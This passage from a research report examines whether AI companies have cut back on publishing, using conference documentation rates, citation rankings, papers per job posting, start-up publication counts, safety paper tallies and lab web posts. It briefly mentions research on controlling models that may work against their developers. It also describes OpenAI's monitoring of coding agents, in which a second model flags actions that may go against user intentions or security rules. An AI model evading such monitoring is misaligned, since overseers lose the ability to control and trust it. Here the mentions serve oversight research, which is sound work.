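- pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the method
- the code itself
- a publicly available dataset
- the division of the data into parts for training and testing
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
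- the settings of the experiment

Documentation improved across the field. The share of papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share that used open datasets rose from 68% to 91%.

They compared the rates for company and academic papers on each of the seven items, at each conference, in each year. Company papers had the higher rate in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. A split that close could easily arise by chance, but academic papers led more often until 2017, and company papers have led more often since 2018.

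If Coakley and colleagues' suggested explanation is right and companies now send conferences only work they can share without harming their interests, that would matter a great deal for the debate about secrecy.

The detailed results don't fit this explanation well. Company papers led in about 140 of the 245 comparisons from 2018 to 2024, but about 65 of those leads came from the 70 comparisons on the two data items, open datasets and training-test splits. On the other five items, academic papers led in about 100 of 175 comparisons.

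Academic papers still shared code more often than company papers in about four-fifths of the comparisons since 2018, and at all five conferences in both 2022 and 2024. If companies were publishing only work without competitive value, they would have little reason to share code less often than universities do. However, a paper can pass the open-data test just by using a well-known public dataset. A company would pass if it used a standard benchmark to test a version of its method that reveals no secrets, and ServiceNow would pass when it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones.

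The timing also doesn't fit this explanation. Company papers pulled ahead in documentation in 2018, when the company share was at or near its peak. If they had become better documented because the valuable ones were disappearing, the improvement should have followed the decline, but it started several years earlier.

A simpler explanation is that many "company" papers may follow academic habits because academics helped to write them. At ICML in 2019, 262 of the 322 papers with a company author also had a university author. In the computer vision data, Kotseruba and colleagues found code for 20% of the joint papers, 17% of the purely academic ones and 13% of those by companies alone. These figures pool ten years in which both joint papers and code sharing became more common, so part of the gap may come from when the papers were published. People also move between the two sectors more often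 than they used to. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studies whether these moves have spread industrial norms to academics, but they could equally spread academic norms to companies.

These results don't rule out that companies withhold their best work. The comparisons record only which group was ahead, so a lead of half a percentage point counts the same as a lead of 20 points. They also leave out papers that companies never submitted. A better test would separate company-only papers from joint ones and check whether company-only papers on core methods became rarer after 2021. Coakley and colleagues' prompt distinguished the two kinds, but they merged them for the analysis because their original test set had only 11 company-only papers, too few to check the model's accuracy.

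### Counts for single companies

Yearly counts for each lab would show changes at frontier labs more clearly. But the published figures come from different people, cover scattered years and use different units. Greydanus (2017) counted 210 authors from Google and DeepMind together at NeurIPS 2017, 108 from Carnegie Mellon University and 70 from Microsoft. For ICML 2017, Paper Copilot lists 104 affiliations for Google, 99 for DeepMind and 73 for Microsoft.

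These also seem to be counts of authors, not papers. DeepMind contributed to 6% of the 434 papers at ICML that year, or about 26, so its 99 author listings average about four per paper. A count of authors can rise because teams grow, even if the company publishes no more papers.

For 2019 the investor Gleb Chuvpilo ranked institutions by their papers at NeurIPS and ICML combined. Google came first with 167.3 points and Stanford second with 82.3, according to ActuIA's *AI Research Rankings 2019* (2019). Chuvpilo apparently divided the credit for joint papers, since the scores include decimals. If each of the roughly 2,200 papers was worth one point, Google had 7.6% of the total. Chuvpilo's 167.3 can't be compared with Greydanus's 210 to show whether Google cut back, because Greydanus counted people at one conference and Chuvpilo counted fractions of papers at two.

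Company names also complicate the count. Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, so an analyst who counts the units separately would see one of them disappear from the conference programme. Lodha's *ML Publication Trends* avoids this by instructing a language model to record Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind all as "Google". That is the right choice for a long series, but it hides any difference between DeepMind's publishing and the rest of Google's.

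Georgetown's PARAT tracker also counted companies' papers at top conferences. CSET's *Using PARAT to Rank Companies by Top AI Conference Publications* used those counts to compare companies' output, but not to follow it from year to year. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed the affiliations on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025. A single year can't show a trend, but the same method would work for earlier years.

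Coakley and colleagues have collected most of the data such a series needs. They released the model's answers for all 56,800 papers and the supporting text it extracted. For the affiliation question, that text is usually the authors' institutions or email addresses. Someone could use this data to count the papers from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in each year from 2014 to 2024 under one rule. The count would end too early to show any effect of the six-month delays reported at Google DeepMind in 2025.

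### The most cited papers

Conference counts give every accepted paper equal weight. Stanford HAI comes closer to measuring importance with its lists of each year's 100 most cited AI publications, which include preprints and model reports. The 2025 edition sorts the papers by the kinds of institution that wrote them. It also counts the papers each organisation contributed to, so Google's papers in the last row overlap with the other rows.

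| Among the 100 most cited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Companies with universities | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Universities only | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Other combinations | 18 | 17 | 26 |
| Papers with a Google author | 15 | 20 | 8 |

(Stanford HAI could not classify two of the papers from 2022.)

The number of company-only papers fell by almost two-thirds in one year. It remained low in 2024, for which Stanford HAI found six in its 2026 edition. Google had seven papers in the 2024 list, the same number as Stanford University. Microsoft had five, down from six in 2023.

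The fall from 19 to 7 is probably too large to be chance. By the same reasoning as for OpenAI's yearly counts, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 19 + 7, about 5.1, and the drop of 12 is more than twice that. Joint papers with universities also declined, so companies didn't just replace solo papers with joint ones. Some of the "other combinations", such as papers by companies and government institutes, also have company authors. Companies therefore took part in at least 54 of the top papers in 2022 and at least 32 in 2023, but the true decline could be smaller than 22.

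Stanford HAI links the fall to competition, writing that many industrial labs are "publishing less frequently or disclosing fewer details". The timing fits Google's policy change in early 2023, but the policy would have taken time to affect publications, and the list can't be used to count the papers any lab withheld.

Because the list always has 100 places, companies could also have lost some of theirs when others wrote more highly cited papers. The number of papers with Chinese authors rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number with American authors fell from 64 to 46. Competition for places also increased as the field grew. Stanford HAI counted about 242,000 AI publications in 2023, nearly 20% more than in 2022, and 258,000 in 2024. A lab that published the same number of equally good papers each year would therefore tend to have fewer in the top 100.

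Even so, growth of 20% can't by itself explain a fall of nearly two-thirds. Company papers have also tended to be cited more than other papers. In the computer vision study, papers by companies alone averaged 23 citations from other papers in the dataset, compared with 10 for academic papers. Färber and Tampakis describe similar results from other parts of AI, although a study of papers from 2004 to 2016 found no significant difference. A sudden drop like this would be surprising if companies were still releasing their most influential work at the old rate.

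Citations take time to build up, and Stanford HAI warns that its lists may change. This could have worked against companies in 2023 if their papers needed longer than academic ones to gain citations. The lists seem fairly stable, judging by the totals for the United States. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the total for 2022 changed from 59 to 58, and the totals for 2021 and 2023 stayed the same. But Stanford HAI may have reused some of its earlier lists, in which case the similar totals would be weak evidence of stability.

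A company can also make the list without disclosing much. The technical reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 were among the most cited publications of 2023. Despite its omissions, the GPT-4 report counts as one highly cited publication, just as the transformer paper would.

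## Papers relative to research staff and company size

A count of papers doesn't account for how many researchers a company employs. A lab that hires quickly can publish more papers but fewer per researcher. A company that lays off half its researchers and then publishes half as many papers has not become more secretive.

Companies rarely disclose how many researchers they have, so analysts need a substitute for headcount. Cottier and colleagues used the number of people who published, and compared companies by citations per author. This works for comparing influence, but it can't detect research that goes unpublished, because people who stop publishing are no longer counted in the denominator. Suppose 100 researchers write 50 papers a year, and the lab then moves 50 of the researchers to confidential projects. The other 50 write 25 papers a year. Papers per publishing author stay at 0.5,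 while papers per researcher fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Papers and job postings from 2013 to 2020

In *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, Page and Heston (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared AI papers with job postings at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. From 2013 to 2019, the five companies published a roughly constant number of AI papers a year, while their yearly postings for researchers with machine learning skills rose more than sevenfold.

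The papers came from Dimensions, a database of scholarly works. Page and Heston used a model trained on arXiv data to pick out papers that belonged in any of six arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, computation and language, multiagent systems, and robotics. These made up 30% of everything the companies published. The postings came from Burning Glass, a firm that collects job advertisements. Page and Heston counted a posting if it required machine learning and Burning Glass had classified the job as "Researcher / Research Associate". These made up 53% of the companies' postings for researchers.

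They then divided each year's papers by that year's postings and found "a consistent downward trend". The trend was similar when they excluded Amazon, where research staff had grown unusually fast.

CSET also used its prediction site, Foretell, to ask the public to forecast the ratio for 2020. The archived question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job* (2020), includes the values for the three previous years. It also includes the values CSET would have calculated in each of those years from the data then available.

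| Papers per posting, five companies | With later data | With data available during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 2019 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 2020 | not given | between 0.9 and 1.2 |

The number of papers per posting dropped in 2018, recovered in 2019, and by 2020 was well above its 2017 level on the comparable figures, so the large decline must have come earlier. If output was flat and postings rose sevenfold, a ratio of 0.73 in 2019 implies about five papers per posting in 2013 (7 × 0.73). From that level, the ratio fell to less than one by 2017.

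Papers per posting fell more than five years before ChatGPT came out, so the competition that followed ChatGPT can't have caused the fall. Companies were also using the freedom to publish to attract researchers at the time. If papers per posting measured openness, the companies' openness would have declined fastest in those years, which is hard to believe.

Late records probably affect this ratio too, because the values CSET would have calculated during each year are 15% to 22% lower than those calculated later.

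### How well postings stand in for researchers

Page and Heston checked their substitute measure against LinkedIn profiles. For the 20 companies with the most postings of this kind over two years, they compared the number of postings with the number of people at each company who listed machine learning as a skill and worked in research. The two numbers were correlated, and they concluded that postings were a usable but imperfect measure of research activity.

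This check shows that companies with more researchers advertise more research jobs, but not that a company's staff grows in step with its postings from year to year, which the trend depends on. For that comparison, Page and Heston had staff numbers at only two dates, June 2019 and June 2020. The number of researchers with machine learning skills rose at all five companies between those dates, by 27% in total.

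Postings are likely to grow faster than staff, because each posting is an attempt to add someone to the researchers a company already has. A lab with 200 researchers might advertise 20 research jobs in 2013, 40 in 2014, and so on up to 140 in 2019. If it filled every job and nobody left, it would have 220 researchers at the end of 2013 and 760 at the end of 2019. Its annual postings would have grown sevenfold and its staff about three and a half times. If it had started with 1,000 researchers, its staff would have grown by only about half.

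Postings also rise and fall with the economy, while most of a company's researchers stay in their jobs. American employers of all kinds posted 39,364 jobs requiring machine learning in the third quarter of 2020 and 60,006 in the first quarter of 2021, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021). The number of people in such jobs can't have grown by half in six months. This may also explain the high ratio for 2020. If the five companies hired less during the pandemic while their existing researchers kept writing, papers per posting would have risen without any change in openness.

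Some of the growth in postings may also reflect "machine learning" becoming a fashionable term. In 2013 a company could advertise for a computer vision researcher without mentioning machine learning. A few years later, an advertisement for the same job would probably have listed it as a requirement.

The flat number of papers is at least as doubtful. In Coakley and colleagues' data on five AI conferences, the total number of papers tripled between 2014 and 2018, and the company share was higher in 2018 than in 2014, so companies as a group more than tripled their papers at these conferences. Some of that growth came from new entrants, but it would be odd if the five largest technology companies had contributed none of it, so Dimensions may have missed many of their papers.

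These doubts greatly affect the result, so the table below gives the change in papers per posting or per researcher between 2013 and 2019 under different assumptions. The second row assumes research staff grew by 27% in each of the six years, the rate in the one year for which Page and Heston had figures.

| Change in the rate, 2013 to 2019 | If papers stayed flat | If papers tripled |
|---|---|---|
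| Postings rose sevenfold | −86% | −57% |
| Research staff rose 4.2-fold | −76% | −29% |

All four combinations give a decline, so papers per researcher probably fell at these companies. But the fall could have been anything from moderate to very steep.

### Why output per researcher might fall

Page and Heston wrote that they had explored the trend but not its cause, and they left three explanations open. The companies might have chosen to publish a smaller percentage of their research. A smaller percentage might have been suitable for publication, as one would expect if new researchers were mostly improving products. Or each paper might have taken more work.

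If the typical project grows from four people to eight and takes just as long, papers per researcher halve even if the lab still publishes everything it finds. Projects naturally grow as models get larger, because someone has to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running and test the outcome. An analyst could measure part of this effect by counting authors per paper, but people who keep the computers running don't always appear as authors.

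An analyst can't separate these explanations with a rate calculated from postings, or even with a perfect headcount. To tell whether a company was withholding research, the analyst would also need to know what the researchers who didn't publish were working on.

### AI start-ups that have never published

In July 2026 John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how scientists do research, and colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv that compares papers with companies and their staff in a different way. It covers AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. According to 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report for China Science Daily, Ioannidis had earlier drawn attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up later exposed as a fraud, and wanted to know whether AI companies showed a similar pattern.

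The team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. They included a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author (the one who answers questions about it). This rule is stricter than full counting and avoids crediting a company for a small contribution, but it also leaves out joint work in which the company did a great deal without supplying either author.

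Of the 2,077 papers found, 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had none. The top 5% of companies, or about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Together, the unicorns produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025.

Ioannidis finds it contradictory that an industry said to be transforming science publishes so little in the scientific literature, and asks how anyone can judge whether its claims are true and reproducible. This is a fair question about how much companies publish. The results don't show whether publishing has declined, though, because they pool papers from the whole period, and a company that never published can't have cut back.

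The sample also leaves out most of the companies at the centre of the debate. Google, Meta and Microsoft trade on the stock market, so they aren't unicorns. Google alone had nearly five times as many AI papers in Epoch AI's full count as all 317 start-ups had under this stricter rule. The unicorns include OpenAI, but a billion-dollar valuation doesn't mean a company trains its own models. A start-up that sells legal software built on another company's model may have no core AI research to publish.

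Even among companies that do research, the share with no papers depends heavily on company size. If a company with 1,000 employees publishes 20 papers a year, a company of 50 with the same rate per employee would average one. If its papers appeared independently, the smaller company would publish nothing in about 37% of years, and a recently founded one could easily have no papers at all. AI unicorns may be getting smaller. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported, using data from the research firm PitchBook, that unicorns' headcounts are shrinking. If more small, young companies reach a billion-dollar valuation, the share of unicorns without papers will tend to rise even if no company changes its publication policy.

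Health-care unicorns have also produced little peer-reviewed or highly cited research, according to an earlier study by Ioannidis and researchers from New York University and Babes-Bolyai University in Romania, which MedCity News reported on. Start-ups in general seem to give papers a low priority, so comparing frontier labs with other start-ups of the same age and size would be more informative than comparing them with universities.

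### Incentives and missing formats

Some AI researchers weren't surprised by the preprint. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta described the transformer paper as a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays Google for it.

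OpenAI's patent record is consistent with this view. ETO lists only 28 AI patent filings by the company between 2015 and 2025, which suggests that it doesn't rely much on patents to protect its methods, although the true number is probably higher because patent data arrive late. Weak patent protection can't explain a decline by itself, because it was just as hard to charge rivals for a neural network design in 2017, when Google published one anyway.

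Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and datasets, had a different objection. Peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for a start-up, so many AI companies announce their models in blog posts and technical reports and release code or data alongside them. Ioannidis and colleagues didn't track this material. Ghosh thinks it matters less where a company publishes than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to check the result and build on it.

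This is a serious gap in the count, but it affects some companies more than others. A start-up that releases its model's weights and training code has disclosed more than many papers contain, yet Ioannidis and colleagues may have counted it as publishing nothing. A company that only announces a product in a blog post has disclosed little. The 317 companies probably include many of both kinds.

### Eight people at OpenAI

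According to the preprint, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight people there had published five or more papers that met the authorship rule.

That comes to about 0.2% of the staff, but the percentage is a poor measure of how many of OpenAI's researchers publish. The 4,500 include sales, support and legal staff. Some researchers may have joined too recently to have written five papers. And under a rule that counts only papers led by someone at the company, researchers get no credit for contributing to papers led by people elsewhere.

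ETO's staff estimates for OpenAI show how much the ratio of papers to staff depends on who is counted as staff. ETO estimated how many people at each company had a high probability of working with AI, and how many had technical skills and a reasonable probability of doing so. The table compares these groups with the eight frequent authors and the average of about 15 AI papers a year in ETO's data.

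| People at OpenAI | Number | Eight authors as a share | AI papers a year per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers (ETO) | 171 | 4.7% | 8.8 |
| Technical staff (ETO) | 672 | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| All employees (许) | about 4,500 | 0.2% | 0.3 |

The highest rate is 26 times the lowest, even though both use the same papers. Part of the gap comes from timing, since ETO last updated its staff data in late 2024 and warns that recent hires may be missing. ETO's 171 is almost certainly too low for a company that was training some of the world's most capable models, and 4,500 is far too high to be the number of researchers. The true number must lie between them, but neither source narrows it down much.

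### Staff figures after 2020

Extending Page and Heston's series to the years after ChatGPT would require yearly counts of papers and researchers at the same companies. Paper counts exist, with the weaknesses already described, but researcher counts are much harder to find.

ETO published yearly counts of papers and patents but not of staff. Its dataset has one staff estimate per company, and ETO advises "extreme caution" with the estimates for companies outside the United States. Older copies of the dataset could supply a few more estimates, but a difference between two copies might come from a change in ETO's sources or methods rather than in staff numbers.

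Epoch AI compiles total staff numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic from company disclosures and press reports to calculate revenue per employee. The totals come out irregularly and don't separate researchers from other staff. They could be used to calculate papers per employee, which almost certainly fell at OpenAI because the company has grown to thousands of employees while publishing a small number of papers each year. But papers per employee would fall at any research lab that added a large sales force, so papers per researcher could have fallen too or stayed the same.

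Job postings offer the longest record. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* trains a model to find postings for people who build AI systems, and applies it to American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. This covers all of Page and Heston's period and more than three years after ChatGPT's release. If the postings can be sorted by employer, someone could calculate papers per posting for Google, Meta and Microsoft through 2025, using one definition of AI staff throughout. That definition is broader than Page and Heston's, because it includes people who fine-tune and deploy models as well as those who design and train them. A company that hired thousands of engineers to put AI into its products would therefore show a drop in papers per posting, even if its research department had not changed.

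Analysts could avoid headcounts by following individual researchers. They could take people who published regularly before joining a frontier lab in 2018 or 2024, and compare how many papers each wrote in the two years before joining and the two years after. Growth in the lab's sales or engineering staff would not affect the result. A much larger drop among those who joined in 2024 would suggest that the lab had changed what it let researchers publish, or what it hired them to do.

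## The subjects and formats in which companies still publish

A lab's total number of papers can hold steady while it publishes fewer on training methods. This could happen at any lab that has a growing safety team and a policy like Anthropic's of publishing safety research and holding back findings about capabilities. More papers on medicine or weather forecasting could also hide the decline. Conversely, a move from papers to web posts can make a lab look like it is publishing less than it is.

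### Safety research at five companies

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected the broadest data on the subjects companies publish on. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. They found most of these by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

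Dividing credit for joint papers by number of authors gives the companies about 1,527 papers. Google and DeepMind together had 969, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. Safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The appendix gives smaller totals, which would make the shares 20% and 14%. By either count, companies gave safety a somewhat larger share than universities did, but about 80% or more of their papers covered other subjects.

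That remainder doesn't measure core research, because Strauss and colleagues studied safety topics and didn't separate training methods from applications in the other papers. They also counted some core research as safety research. Their alignment category covers work on making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", which includes much of the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

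Companies' safety research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. About nine papers were on medicine, although the search terms, such as "hospital" and "clinician", would have missed many other medical papers. These figures provide no evidence that medical papers were replacing research on language models.

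Strauss and colleagues report "some evidence of a broad-based decline" in generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that its move from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models probably contributed.

However, the number of papers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell noticeably that year, even though universities had no commercial models like Gemini to protect and AI publications as a whole were still growing. The data end in March 2025, when OpenAlex may not yet have included many records for 2024, so at least part of the decline is probably an artefact of missing records. DeepMind's output fell more steeply than the universities', so some of its decline may be real.

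The data have other gaps that would matter more in a study of core research. Meta's count of 64 papers is implausibly low, even allowing for the divided credit, since ETO lists 1,746 AI papers from the company for 2019 to 2024. The dataset also lacks OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations and described a method behind ChatGPT. It has only a record of an earlier version, without those citations.

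### Safety papers at the leading labs

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, had earlier made a smaller count, mostly by hand, of papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked at the company, and if it was about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They left out Google Brain's papers from before its April 2023 merger with DeepMind, and research on reducing the risks of models already in use.

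The review covered 80 papers: 31 on better ways to use human feedback in training, 19 on mechanistic interpretability (working out what the numbers inside a model represent), ten on robustness and nine on tests for dangerous capabilities. No other subject had more than three. The review found no papers on how to control a model that may be working against its developer, though OpenAI has since published on the subject. The first version missed some relevant papers because of a coding error, which was corrected in September 2024.

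Delaney and colleagues warn that labs may do safety research without publishing it, for several reasons. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors or foreign governments. A paper on defending a model against attacks could teach attackers how to get past the defence. Researchers may also not want to write a paper. Interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, which may partly explain its large share of the 80 papers.

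Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated AI companies at a project called AI Lab Watch, started from their data to compile *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*. He was more selective and focused on extreme risks, but also included code, data and other substantial work released without a paper. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, uses a version of this list extended to 31 May 2026.

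| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The first three labs together had 22 publications in 2023 and 38 in 2025, and their pace in early 2026 would give 48 over a full year. Google DeepMind's fall from 13 to 9 could be due to chance. Anthropic's rise from 7 to 20 is probably too large for that, but the institute's staff took over the list from Stein-Perlman partway through 2025 and may have judged papers differently. Stein-Perlman also warned that his choices were "somewhat inconsistent" and that he mostly ignored joint work with outsiders.

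These counts suggest that the leading labs haven't cut back on publishing safety research. They don't establish that safety papers have replaced papers on training methods, because safety research has grown across the whole field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). A lab whose researchers followed the field's interests would publish more safety papers even if it withheld nothing.

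A count of safety papers is also a poor measure of a company's openness in other respects. The Future of Life Institute lists no safety publications from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek lets people download its models and has released checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training).

### What labs list on their own websites

A lab's own website should be a good place to see what it publishes, since it includes blog posts that bibliographic databases miss. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023.

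OpenAI averaged about six items a year, Anthropic 17 and DeepMind 78. The 13-fold gap between DeepMind and OpenAI overstates the difference in their research output, because DeepMind's index lists individual papers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to post on their company blogs. OpenAI also seems to have been more selective than Anthropic. One post may summarise a year's work by a large team, while a paper in the index may describe a single experiment.

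The analysis then used a Google language model to estimate from each title whether the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen without any cut in safety research, because teams working on products such as its coding tool Claude Code began to post more. An item labelled "capabilities" could describe either a training method or a new feature, and the two are hard to tell apart from titles alone.

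Companies also publish reviews of their own research. *Google Research 2025* (Matias, 2025) gives far more space to science, health, weather and education than to the design of AI models, but it includes some core AI research, such as Titans and Nested Learning. Titans is a neural network architecture with a memory that keeps learning as the model reads, which helps it handle very long inputs. Nested Learning treats a model's architecture and its training procedure as one system, and is meant to stop models from losing old skills when they learn new ones.

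Google still publishes on architecture and optimisation, although a list of highlights can't show whether it does so less often than before. Google Research is also a separate division from Google DeepMind. Matias says Nested Learning could help build future models, so Google could publish it without disclosing how it trains its current ones.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) suggests that companies have also moved their joint research with universities towards language models, multimodal models and building datasets, and away from basic optimisation algorithms. This is a possible explanation for patterns in co-authorship, not a direct count of subjects. Such a shift would partly be a change within core research, which includes data and language model training.

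### Research released as web posts

Companies have less reason to go through peer review if they can reach their audience without it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) suggests that top conferences have become less important to big technology companies for getting citations and attention.

Public rankings for SWE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems fix real software bugs, provide some direct evidence that blog posts now serve some of the purposes of papers. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) examined the documents describing each entry on two of these rankings. Blog posts were the second most common type, with 18 entries on one ranking and 38 on the other. The entries are mostly software repair tools, so they show how developers report results in an applied area, not how labs report training methods.

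Three examples from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the labs' main research. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI opened a separate blog for research on alignment, or making models behave as people intend. According to its post *Hello World*, the blog's posts "won't be full research papers" and share work that the company otherwise wouldn't have published. Naomi Bashkansky, who worked on the alignment team, wrote in *Announcing* that much of the team's research had been too short or informal for the company's main blog.

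The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and instead look for partial methods that help with practical safety problems. It planned to judge its progress more by performance on measurable test tasks.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI described on its website how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. A second model reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning and use of software tools, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break security rules. A university group might well have described such a system in a paper.

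In these three cases, web posts seem to have added to what outsiders could read. OpenAI says so directly about its alignment blog, and a research team's change of strategy would rarely have become a conference paper. The cases show that a count limited to papers now misses substantial work, but because all three are about safety, they don't show that labs have moved core research from papers to posts.

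The formats also differ in what they offer a reader:

| Format | Method | Data | Review | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Usually full enough to follow the experiments | Often public datasets, but sometimes private ones | Outside researchers, before publication | Fixed version in the proceedings |
| Preprint | Similar to a conference paper | Similar to a conference paper | None needed | Dated versions, with older ones still available |
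| Model report | As much as the developer chooses | Often a general description | None needed | The developer can revise or replace it |
| Web post | Anything from a summary to a full account | Sometimes a link to data | Usually none, apart from readers' comments | The site's owner can edit or remove it |
| Code or model weights | Exact for the released parts, often without reasons | Often no training data | Users can run their own tests | Copies may survive if the developer withdraws it |

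A company can combine these formats. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends releasing a dated preprint with code and evidence that others can check, then using journal review for claims that should last. A web post that links to a preprint and working code can be more useful than a conference paper with neither. If a company publishes only a post, others may be unable to check the result, and readers may be unable to find the original text if the company changes it.

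### How to decide which papers are core

To test whether labs publish less core research, someone would have to label their papers by subject. A reasonable rule is to count a paper as core if its main result would change how people design or train a general-purpose model, but not if it would change how they test, regulate or apply a finished one. Two people would label the same few hundred papers separately, compare their answers and tighten the rule wherever they disagreed. They could then have a language model label the rest and check its accuracy on papers from every year.

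Even a fairly accurate classifier would understate a decline in the share of papers that are core. Suppose 20% of a lab's papers are core, and the classifier recognises 90% of them but mislabels 5% of the others as core. The measured core share would be 22% (0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%). If the true share then fell to 10%, the measured share would fall to 13.5%, a drop of only 39% when the true share had halved.

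Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful, and Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". Their largest category, with 31 of the labs' 80 safety papers, is about this kind of training. Counting those papers as core research would reduce the labs' safety total by 39%.

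Interpretability usually involves studying a finished model, so most of it would fall outside core research. But a researcher who finds out why a model makes a certain kind of mistake may also have found a way to train a better one. Efficiency research is similarly hard to classify. Google Research works on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it, so the larger model produces its answers faster. This technique doesn't affect the large model's training, but a lab that can run its models more cheaply can also afford more reinforcement learning, which requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers.

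Changing the definition of core research can turn a measured decline into a rise. A lab might publish 20 papers on architecture and optimisation and 10 on human feedback in one year, then 12 and 20 three years later. If only architecture and optimisation count as core, its core output has fallen by 40%. If human feedback counts too, it has risen from 30 papers to 32. A careful study would report both results, or let a paper belong to more than one category.

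Existing studies mostly assign each paper to a single category. Silva uses ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, and describes the definitions of these categories as the main design decision. Safety includes both alignment and interpretability, so a paper on training with human feedback would probably go there. General machine learning contains all the remaining papers, including many on applications, so it doesn't isolate work on core methods. ETO's subject categories for company papers, such as vision and robotics, don't either.

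Another approach is to trace the techniques used in successful models back to their sources, as Cottier and colleagues did. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) provides a newer catalogue of techniques from leading open models and estimates how much computing power each one took to develop. Such a list leaves out minor papers and avoids most arguments about what is core, because every technique on it has helped someone build a capable model. But both lists miss any technique that a developer keeps secret.

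Nobody appears to have published yearly counts of each lab's core papers over a long period. The closest attempt counted items on the labs' websites. It had a "capabilities" label but reported only the share of items about safety, using three lists that aren't comparable.

Researchers could build a better series by labelling which of the conference papers that *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers are core research. They would also need to label the labs' preprints and web posts by the same rule to distinguish a fall in core research from a change of format.

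## Technical detail in model reports from GPT-3 to 2026

A lab can also publish less by including less technical detail in each document. The simplest way to measure this is to check for the same details in every document that developers issued for their main models.

### Nine details to look for

The checklist used here has nine items:

- parameter count: how many adjustable numbers the model contains
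- architecture: the layout of the network, such as the number and type of layers
- training tokens: the amount of training text, measured in words and pieces of words
- data sources and mix: where the text came from, and how much came from each source
- compute: the total number of calculations in training, or the hours of chip time
- hardware: the type and number of chips
- optimiser settings: the learning rate and other values that control how training changes the parameters
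- post-training method: how the developer turned a raw text predictor into a useful assistant
- ablations: tests that remove or change one component at a time to find out what it contributes

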